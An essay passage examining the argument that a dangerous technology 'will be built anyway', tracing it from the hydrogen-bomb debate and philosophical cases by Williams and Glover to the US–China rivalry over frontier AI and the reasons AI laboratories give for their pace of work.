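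The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met at the end of October with Oppenheimer in the chair. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build the Super. They said it was by no means certain that the Russians would have one within ten years. Six of them wrote that an American programme would "not prove a deterrent" to a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. By this reasoning, the United States had no reason to build a Super even if the Soviets were going to.

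The six wanted America to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge, and thought it highly probable that existing instruments would detect another country's programme by the time it reached a test. Asking the only other likely builder to join would have tested, at least a little, the claim that the weapon would be built anyway.

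Strauss put the supporters' reasoning to Henry Smyth, a physicist and fellow commissioner, in three written questions, which Galison and Bernstein reproduce. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two, whether the Russians could make a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. The third was whether the United States could afford to be without one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked whether the country could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible. He was right that the third answer doesn't follow from the first two, but Truman seems to have thought that it did. According to a State Department official's later account, the president asked whether the Russians could do it and, when his advisers said yes, replied that in that case there was no choice. Truman announced the programme on 31 January 1950.

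The supporters were probably right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Soviet leaders to give it up, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, well within the committee's ten years.

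McMahon also found a weak point in the committee's main reply. He asked why the Super should be singled out for special objection if it would add nothing to the existing arsenal. He estimated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to devastate the thousand square miles that one Super might destroy. Galison and Bernstein point out that the committee's members also didn't explain why they had supported slower work on the weapon since 1947 if it was so wicked. Still, their reply didn't depend on their forecast. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York) that they had been basically correct. His verdict depends on guessing how an arms race would have gone if America had held back, which nobody can check.

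In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable. But his committee had considered a Soviet bomb in 1949 and hadn't thought it decisive. At his security hearing in 1954 he gave a different explanation. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He had told the Los Alamos scientists something similar in 1945, and both times his reason had nothing to do with what anyone else was going to build.

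### An opening argument and a consolation

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined for another reason before Oppenheimer told them that such work couldn't be stopped. Sam Altman, who went on to lead the AI company OpenAI, started from the belief that the work was inevitable. On 25 May 2015, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk a proposal. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit organization. Musk replied two hours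 later that it was probably worth a conversation, and they and several others founded OpenAI that December.

Altman claimed from the start that advanced AI would be built anyway, so the claim wasn't a substitute for a reason that had failed, but it could still be a poor reason. In the email, he treated the technology as inevitable, which left only the question of who should build it. His answer was anyone but Google. He gave no argument for this, though Musk may not have needed one. Altman's plan could also affect the outcome he was predicting, because a new laboratory with many of the field's best researchers might bring the technology sooner.

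Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, used the argument when looking back on his career. In 2023, after leaving Google, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. As Fortune (2023) reported, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He called it an excuse, and he wasn't using it to justify carrying on. If the argument is true, he may have less to reproach himself for, but someone deciding whether to start work tomorrow still needs a reason to do it.

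### What "anyway" leaves out

Suppose the baker's husband asks why she wants to sign the lease, and she says that somebody will open a bakery on that street anyway. He might reasonably take that as a reason not to sign. At most, her reply answers a neighbour's objection to vans arriving at five in the morning, since the vans will come whoever runs the shop, but it doesn't explain why she should be the one to run it.

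People who say a weapon will be built anyway usually apply the argument to its harm and forget to apply it to its benefit. The government should abandon the half-built project described earlier because finishing it would cost 30 and do harm worth 60 for a benefit of 40. If another government will certainly finish the same thing, with the same good and bad effects, then both the harm and the benefit will happen either way. Neither is a reason for or against finishing, so the government would spend 30 without changing the outcome.

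Similarly, a physicist can't easily say both that Los Alamos would finish the bomb without him and that he is staying to end the war sooner. If the project would do just as well without him, his staying won't shorten the war. He has a reason to stay only if he expects to change something.

Usually a participant could change something, because "it will be built anyway" leaves open when the thing will be built, who will build it, how many countries will have it, and how careful they will be. Teller conceded that Americans could delay the hydrogen bomb by some years, but seemed to think this hardly mattered. Compton thought in 1945 that they should revisit the question in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make the weapon safe or unnecessary. Within about three years he had changed his mind and wanted America to have it first. Delay is most useful to people who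 have a plan for the time, and it can be dangerous if only one side delays, as McMahon feared.

A scientist who joins a project because the other side will have the weapon anyway may also help the other side get it, and get it sooner. In December 1949 the General Advisory Committee endorsed a memorandum which argued that an American hydrogen bomb would inevitably help the Soviets make theirs.

### If thirty people left

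The prediction that a project will be built anyway can be true if one person leaves but false if many do. Suppose a project employs 100 specialists and fails if 30 of them leave. If nobody else is leaving, any one of them can truthfully say that the work will continue without them. If all 100 reason this way, they all stay and the project succeeds. But if 29 have already left, one more departure ends it, and none of the remaining 71 can truthfully say that it will be built without them.

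Managers may be able to replace some of the people who leave, but enough departures would still stop the project. If they can find ten new specialists, 40 people have to leave instead of 30. If they can hire as many as they like, the project will be built even if the whole group leaves. So "they would just replace us" is a claim about how many other people could do the job and would agree to.

In October 1944 Teller estimated that about 100 scientists and technicians would be enough to develop the hydrogen bomb. After 1949 he was trying to recruit them, which he wouldn't have needed to do if America was certain to build it whoever took part. The Atomic Energy Commission's chairman and his colleagues (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*) advised Truman in a memorandum that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and doubted it would get this unless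 leading scientists understood and supported the policy. Some scientists refused to work on the bomb, but enough agreed.

The specialists in the example could solve their problem by each signing a pledge to leave if 29 others do. If only twelve sign, nobody has to leave. But they have to be able to talk to one another, and the secrecy at Los Alamos left people who shared Rotblat's doubts little chance of finding out how many of them there were.

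A larger difficulty is that 30 Americans can stop only an American project. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had its own specialists, who were much less free to leave. For "it will be built anyway" to be false worldwide, enough people in every capable country would have to refuse, or their governments would have to agree to stop. The example doesn't show that a walkout would have prevented the hydrogen bomb.

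### The chemist's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of a person in this position for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a newly qualified chemist with young children, is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that the laboratory won't disappear if he refuses, and that the job will go to another man who has no scruples and will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

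A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams disagreed. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to put it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results.

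Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He also began with a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare and says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover noticed that a hired assassin could say the same. But unlike Williams, he thought that whether a choice is right depends largely on its results, so he couldn't simply reply that George shouldn't take part in wrongdoing, whatever the results. He suspected that people who refuse on that ground care too much about their own virtue.

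Glover replied that people often underestimate the difference they make. He imagined a hundred bandits who find a hundred villagers eating lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, he has plainly done harm. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager could notice any one bandit's theft, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when that share is too small to notice. He also counted side effects, such as making it easier for the next person to join. But if an act really makes no difference and has no side effects, an outlook like Glover's gives little reason to object to it.

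The two philosophers therefore disagree most about George, whose case Williams designed so that taking the job does some good. If the zealous chemist develops a worse poison than George would have, its victims have some reason to wish that George had taken the job despite his scruples. But George's colleague has told him exactly who will take the job if he refuses and how that man will behave. Real scientists seldom know this, and the person who makes such a prediction is often trying to hire them.

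### A careful participant

George's colleague is really saying that somebody will build the weapon anyway, but that George would affect how. This is a much better argument than saying George makes no difference, because it gives him a positive reason to take part. Oppenheimer's list of motives in 1945 included a version of this argument for a whole country, the feeling that no place offered a better chance of a reasonable outcome than the United States. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, at first refused to return there to work on the hydrogen bomb, then changed his mind. He later told an interviewer that somebody else would have done the work, and that he thought he might be a force for disarmament if he was there. He said this had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

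To support this argument, a participant has to name something they would do differently from whoever would otherwise have the job, and show that they would have the power to do it. They also have to consider whether they would speed up the work, since a physicist skilled enough to make a weapon safer could probably also help finish it sooner.

Some jobs on the hydrogen bomb did need a sceptic. In 1947 Fermi said that the project needed a theorist as able as Teller but highly pessimistic about whether the bomb would work. A year earlier, the physicist Philip Morrison had begged his colleague Robert Serber to attend a conference on the Super, because he feared that enthusiasts would otherwise dominate it. Morrison wanted the president and other top officials to make any decision to go ahead. Serber went, and the conference's report concluded that the bomb would probably work. It added, as Morrison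 had wanted, that further decisions belonged to "the highest national policy", though it might have said so without Serber.

The General Advisory Committee's experience is more discouraging evidence. Its members were among the country's most respected scientists and had an official right to advise. None of them supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them within about three months. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. Insiders may have more influence over how a government builds something than over whether it does. Bethe became an important adviser on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but he already had a great reputation from the Manhattan Project, so it is hard to say how much of his influence came from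 working on the hydrogen bomb.

Altman made a similar argument in his email on behalf of an organization, and at least he included promises that people could check. The technology would belong to the world, and the project would obey regulation and "aggressively support" it. Two years later, the founders were still arguing about who would control the result. In a September 2017 email, which Internal Tech Emails also prints, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had been careless and that the prospect of making money within a few years had been driving their decisions. They recalled that the group had feared a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and said the structure they were now negotiating could give Musk absolute control instead. They deserve credit for raising the problem, as a careful participant should, but their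 email also shows that the decision to have "someone other than Google" build the technology hadn't settled who would be in charge, or whether they would be any safer.

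## Has the China rationale for frontier AI work weakened?

The rival in Altman's 2015 email was Google, but by July 2024, when he was running OpenAI, it was China. In the Washington Post article "Who Will Control the Future of AI?", he wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead the way to AI that benefited everyone, or authoritarian governments would use the technology to entrench their power, and that there was "no third option." He added that America was ahead but its rivals would spend enormous sums to overtake it, and that China had said it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

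Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main American competitors, made a more detailed case in his January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled investors with a cheap and capable model, and Amodei wanted the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything by about 2026 or 2027, and thought building such systems would take millions of chips. He feared that if China got the chips, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States did, and could come to dominate the world. He wrote that American companies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

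Both men were asking for government policies that would help their own companies. They were also using the threat of a rival to justify frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the work of building their successors. Like the argument for the atomic bomb, this argument can fail in several ways. Nobody thinks China has surrendered or collapsed, but it might not be trying to compete, it might be too far behind, or it might be willing to accept limits. The American lead might also be impossible to keep.

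### What China is trying to do

The Chinese government's main plans for AI are about using it. Altman's date of 2030 comes from a 2017 state plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, published years before ChatGPT. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, calls for AI in science, factories, shops, public services and government. Its targets are for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that mainly wanted to reach superhuman AI first would probably choose a different target.

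Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought American talk of a race had become a justification for building faster and regulating less, and might provoke a real one.

Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that this was the company's goal, and that it was short of advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025, the same month that Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The size of that commitment suggests Alibaba is serious, though executives have reason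 to exaggerate their ambitions to investors. The evidence about the government is more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses.

As with the German bomb, whether China is trying depends on what counts as trying. Well-funded Chinese companies are plainly working to build the most capable models they can, but there is no good public evidence of a secret national crash programme. The American effort is also mostly the work of companies, so a definition that counted only government programmes would imply that the United States wasn't racing either.

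The policy of spreading AI is also less reassuring than it looks, because a country that puts AI agents into most of its economy needs many chips and data centres, and could later use some of them to train more powerful models.

China could also be dangerous without pursuing AGI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. These dangers are reasons to build defences, but they don't show that anyone has to reach AGI by a particular date.

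### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

People usually describe the gap between American and Chinese AI as the number of months between an American model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. A seven-month gap means that the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American one was seven months ago. China won't necessarily reach today's American level in seven months, although that has been a fair guess so far.

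Published estimates compare different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | The best American and Chinese models, on an index that combines many tests | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Models that anyone can download and models that companies keep to themselves, from any country | 4 to 8 months |
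| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese AI, in his own judgement | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. The institute's figure is relevant because many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, but it isn't an estimate of China's position. Amodei's figure is the least independent of the three, since he wants the government to protect the American lead. However, it doesn't make his side look much better. In January 2025 he judged that DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older, so by his estimates the gap had hardly changed in almost two years.

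All such figures have the same weaknesses. Companies can train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Researchers can compare only the models they have access to, and both sides may be holding back better ones. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An average over many tests can hide a much larger or smaller gap on the one task that matters, such as breaking into computer systems.

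The gap in hardware is much larger. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip restrictions at the time, and the number of orders doesn't directly measure the gap.

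A country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in making models because it doesn't have to make all the chips it uses. Chinese companies have bought Nvidia processors and rented others in foreign data centres. They can also learn from published research and from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's models without permission. If those routes close, the gap in models may widen towards the gap in chips. The US Commerce Department moved to close one route on 16 November 2026, when it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

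On this evidence, China is still close enough to matter as a rival, unlike Germany in 1945. Chinese companies already sell models used worldwide. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What a lead of eight months would buy

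American companies have kept their lead for several years, so in one sense they can hold it. But with a steady lead of about eight months, Chinese companies will have any dangerous technology about eight months after American companies build it. Such a lead is enough for someone who only wants to make sure that China isn't first, but keeping the technology out of China's hands requires a different plan.

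Amodei answered this in his 2025 essay, arguing that AI systems may eventually help build better AI systems, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". There is now some evidence that AI speeds up the work. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

Suppose an American laboratory is eight months ahead when its models become good enough to double its pace. Over the next eight months it makes sixteen months' worth of progress at the old rate. The Chinese laboratory then reaches the level where the American one sped up, and doubles its own pace. It has sixteen months' worth of progress to make up at twice the old speed, so it is still eight months behind. Each month of the lead is now more valuable, because it represents twice as much progress.

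The lead lasts only if something stops the follower from speeding up in the same way. A shortage of chips might do it, because a laboratory needs them to run the AI systems that help with its research. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on the export controls he was defending. The leader could also use its eight months to do something the rival can't undo, such as gaining a military advantage. The argument also makes the rivalry more frightening for China, which has to worry about what the leader plans to do with those months.

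It is unclear whether the export controls will hold. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. A few days later, President Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). This version of the "it will be built anyway" argument leaves out when China would build the chips and how good they would be. If China is many years behind, the delay from withholding chips could be very valuable.

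Faster American work may also help China. If Chinese laboratories do learn from American models, each new American model gives them something better to learn from, much as the General Advisory Committee expected of an American hydrogen bomb. Other countries benefit too, because many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, a report from spring 2026 found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than American models did.

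A laboratory can also use its lead to be more cautious. If the American laboratory slowed to half speed while the Chinese one kept its pace, it would lose half a month of its lead every month, so an eight-month lead would last sixteen months and a four-month lead would last eight. If the Chinese laboratory relied on copying, it would slow down too and the lead would last longer. People who say they want a lead to have time for safety should therefore be willing to use some of it, and we can check whether they do.

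### Talks with China

Most versions of the China rationale assume that China would keep going if America stopped. This assumption became easier to test in 2026, when the two governments discussed AI risks directly. By 24 September they had held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with its next session due by November. Officials from the Biden administration had also met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

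The American and Chinese accounts agreed on those arrangements but differed on what to call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. This disagreement is minor, but the announcement had settled little. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

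On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit describe their remarks on AI but mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials met as planned.

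Bessent announced after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released afterwards. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but named no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has said how it would check that the other was keeping the new promise.

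Trump said the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. At the summit he had told the other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump was therefore avoiding limits because of the competition with China, while people in American companies justified competing on the grounds that China supposedly refused limits.

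China has at least said repeatedly that it wants to cooperate. Its foreign ministry said in July that it was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI. At a conference in Shanghai the same month, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But in that speech he was asking for open-source models and help for developing countries, and sharing models more widely is nearly the opposite of limiting how powerful they become.

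### "A club whose membership rules have been drafted"

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's call in September 2026 for leading laboratories to slow down suggests that an agreement would be hard to reach. He proposed that the United States try to bring China under similar restrictions but keep its chip controls, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that one aim of the proposal was "to blunt China's AI advance". It compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

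Global Times went further and applied something like the conduct test, arguing that Anthropic would have slowed down if it believed in doing so. Instead, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had agreed to buy computing power worth well over $100 billion. That was a fair criticism in September, though Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But state newspapers have an interest too, and would have had reason to dismiss the proposal whatever Anthropic did, so their rejection is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity.

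It is better evidence of how China would receive such an offer. The Chinese newspapers saw Amodei's proposal as a trick, which is how Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint. They had some grounds, because a freeze that kept the chip controls would keep China behind the United States, and a country that thinks it can catch up has little reason to sign one. When the Soviet Union first accepted a freeze on long-range missile launchers, in 1972, it already had more ICBMs than the United States.

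The same China Daily article also called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and described the coming dialogue as an opportunity. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control. The record doesn't show that China will never accept limits, or that it is ready to. The evidence would be much better if an American government had offered to limit its own most advanced work in return for limits on China's, with each side able to check the other's compliance. Fermi and Rabi proposed a similar invitation, but Truman never tried it.

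### Which versions have weakened

People who joined frontier AI work because they thought the Chinese state was secretly rushing to build AGI have lost much of their reason for doing so. The government's published plans are mostly about adoption, and companies are doing the ambitious work openly. The belief that America can win the race permanently has also weakened, although a chip shortage could revive it. Altman's claim that there is no third option looks less convincing than it did in 2024. The American and Chinese governments are discussing incident warnings and might later discuss limits, though they have agreed on very little so far.

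A more modest version of the China rationale is that Chinese companies will match American models within about a year, that an authoritarian government will be able to use what they build, and that the United States shouldn't fall behind. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 refuted this, and the steady gap between American and Chinese models supports it. But it justifies only keeping up or staying a little ahead, not going as fast as possible. It also gives people at the leading company less reason to hurry than people at a company that is behind.

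People can use the size of the gap with China to support almost any conclusion. A laboratory can say that a six-month gap leaves no time to slow down, and that a two-year gap is a valuable lead it mustn't waste. Critics can call a large gap proof that there is no threat and a small one proof that racing doesn't work. Each of these arguments may be sound on its own, but a person who would accept whichever one suited the latest figure isn't relying on the figure. Anyone who cites the gap as a reason for their work could write down now how large or small it would have to become before they slowed down or left.

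## What reasons other than China do AI laboratories and researchers give?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he was a biologist who went into AI in 2014 to cure diseases, because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that prompted his January 2025 essay on staying ahead of China, did not exist in 2014. He was writing twelve years later, in the month his company went public, so his account alone doesn't settle why he joined, though older documents help.

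### Which reasons came first

People at AI companies give three main reasons for their work besides competition with China. They want the benefits of the technology, they want to set safety standards that other companies will copy, and they want a lead that gives them time to be cautious. Only reasons that appeared after the China rationale could be substitutes for it.

The first reason given was AI's benefits. OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to advance AI in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. They named no rival in public, although Altman had named Google in private.

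The aim of setting standards also predates the main statements about China. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, it said that similar policies at other laboratories might create a "race to the top", in which companies competed to be safe. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, the company repeated an older reason when it called building a dangerous technology "a calculated bet" that it is better to have careful developers at the front than careless ones.

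In April 2025, after making his case for staying ahead, Amodei wrote in "The Urgency of Interpretability" that if democracies had a clear lead over China, they might "spend" part of it on learning to see what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic had told governments at the Paris AI summit that February that democratic societies must lead.

| Reason | An early dated statement | Before the China case of 2024 and 2025? | Does it need a rival? |
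|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | OpenAI's founders, December 2015 | Yes | No |
| Setting safety standards from the front | Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes | Yes, less careful developers anywhere |
| A lead to spend on caution | Amodei, April 2025 | No | Yes, one that is behind |

Amodei was already making part of the China argument in July 2023, when he told the Senate that the United States should secure its supply of chips to keep its lead. In November 2026 he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The companies have mostly kept the China rationale and added other reasons to it, so substitution is more of an issue for individual researchers, who may have joined for one reason and now rely on another.

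### What the benefits would justify

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His sincerity is hard to doubt, and curing disease is a good reason for somebody to build the technology.

The hope of medical cures is a weaker reason for building AI fast than for building it at all. Suppose that AI medicine would prevent a third of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Since eight billion people are alive, a year's delay that lowered this chance by a quarter of a percentage point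 would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. These numbers are guesses, and they leave out people who haven't been born yet, but anyone who expects the cures and believes the danger is that large should want a long delay.

The usual answer is that a delay by one company wouldn't lower the risk, because others would carry on. That may be true, but the argument again depends on a rival. The benefits of AI also don't explain why any particular company has to lead, since a cure for cancer is worth the same whichever company's model finds it.

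Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everybody joined it. The answer would show whether he is working mainly because of rivals or has another reason that would remain without them. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and, in a single sentence, cited authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Readers can't tell which of the three would have to stop being true for him to change his mind.

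### Setting standards from the front

Amodei describes how one company can influence the standards of others. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He says a leading company has more influence on others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on the whole.

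There is some evidence that other laboratories copy Anthropic. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's 2026 promise to admit outside evaluators. But the British government had been asking companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

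The reason passes the timing test, because Anthropic gave it early. It does less well on the fresh-start test. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. An heir who had just inherited Anthropic and cared only about the industry's standards might therefore prefer to stay a few months behind, keeping most of the influence while hurrying other companies less. Mowshowitz makes a similar point. The reason supports having a careful company near the front, but showing that the company should be first takes a further argument.

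The policy has moved in that direction. Zarkesh, who wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about the end of August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do any research on making models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If he is right, people at Anthropic have used one reason to justify three different policies, and someone who accepted that reason for the first policy hasn't necessarily accepted it for the third.

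Zarkesh also noticed that much of Anthropic's case for leading is that it doesn't trust its rivals to lead, especially OpenAI, so Anthropic's staff have a motive to think badly of them. The more charitably they view those rivals, the harder it is to justify their own speed. He was unsettled when competitors began to share Anthropic's concerns, because it made him less comfortable with what he had done.

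He is describing a condition that would remove the reason for staying in front. Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that on 12 September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within hours of his call to slow down. Agreeing on social media is easy, and Mok points out that all of them had commercial and political interests in what they said. But if their companies do act on it, Anthropic will have succeeded, like the polio foundation with its vaccine, and will need to say what purpose being in front still serves.

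### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise was a good condition for stopping and a standard for others to copy. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that it dropped this promise, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

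Defenders of the change can say that a company that keeps such a promise alone leaves the frontier to companies that never made it. They can also say that voluntary policies are useful trials for future laws, even when some fail. Both points are fair, but a company that wants to be copied has to expect rivals to copy its retreats too, and this one showed that a pledge can lapse when keeping it becomes expensive. Zarkesh notes that Anthropic also retreated from its decision to end an arrangement under which it keeps none of its business customers' data.

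The pledge's replacement is less precise. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Anthropic itself will judge whether it believes this. Hubinger has already said, in a post that Mok reprints, that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. That apparently isn't enough to meet the condition, and nobody outside the company can say what would be.

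While the new policy was coming into force, though, Anthropic was holding back Mythos, its most capable model at the time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote in October that keeping Mythos from general release between February and June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So in the same months that Anthropic withdrew its promise, it did something rather like what it had promised. The withdrawal still matters, because good behaviour doesn't give staff and competitors the assurance that a promise does.

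### Evaluators, six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier offered three things that outsiders can examine. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six people from METR this access. Four METR researchers had also spent eleven weeks there for a report, published on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

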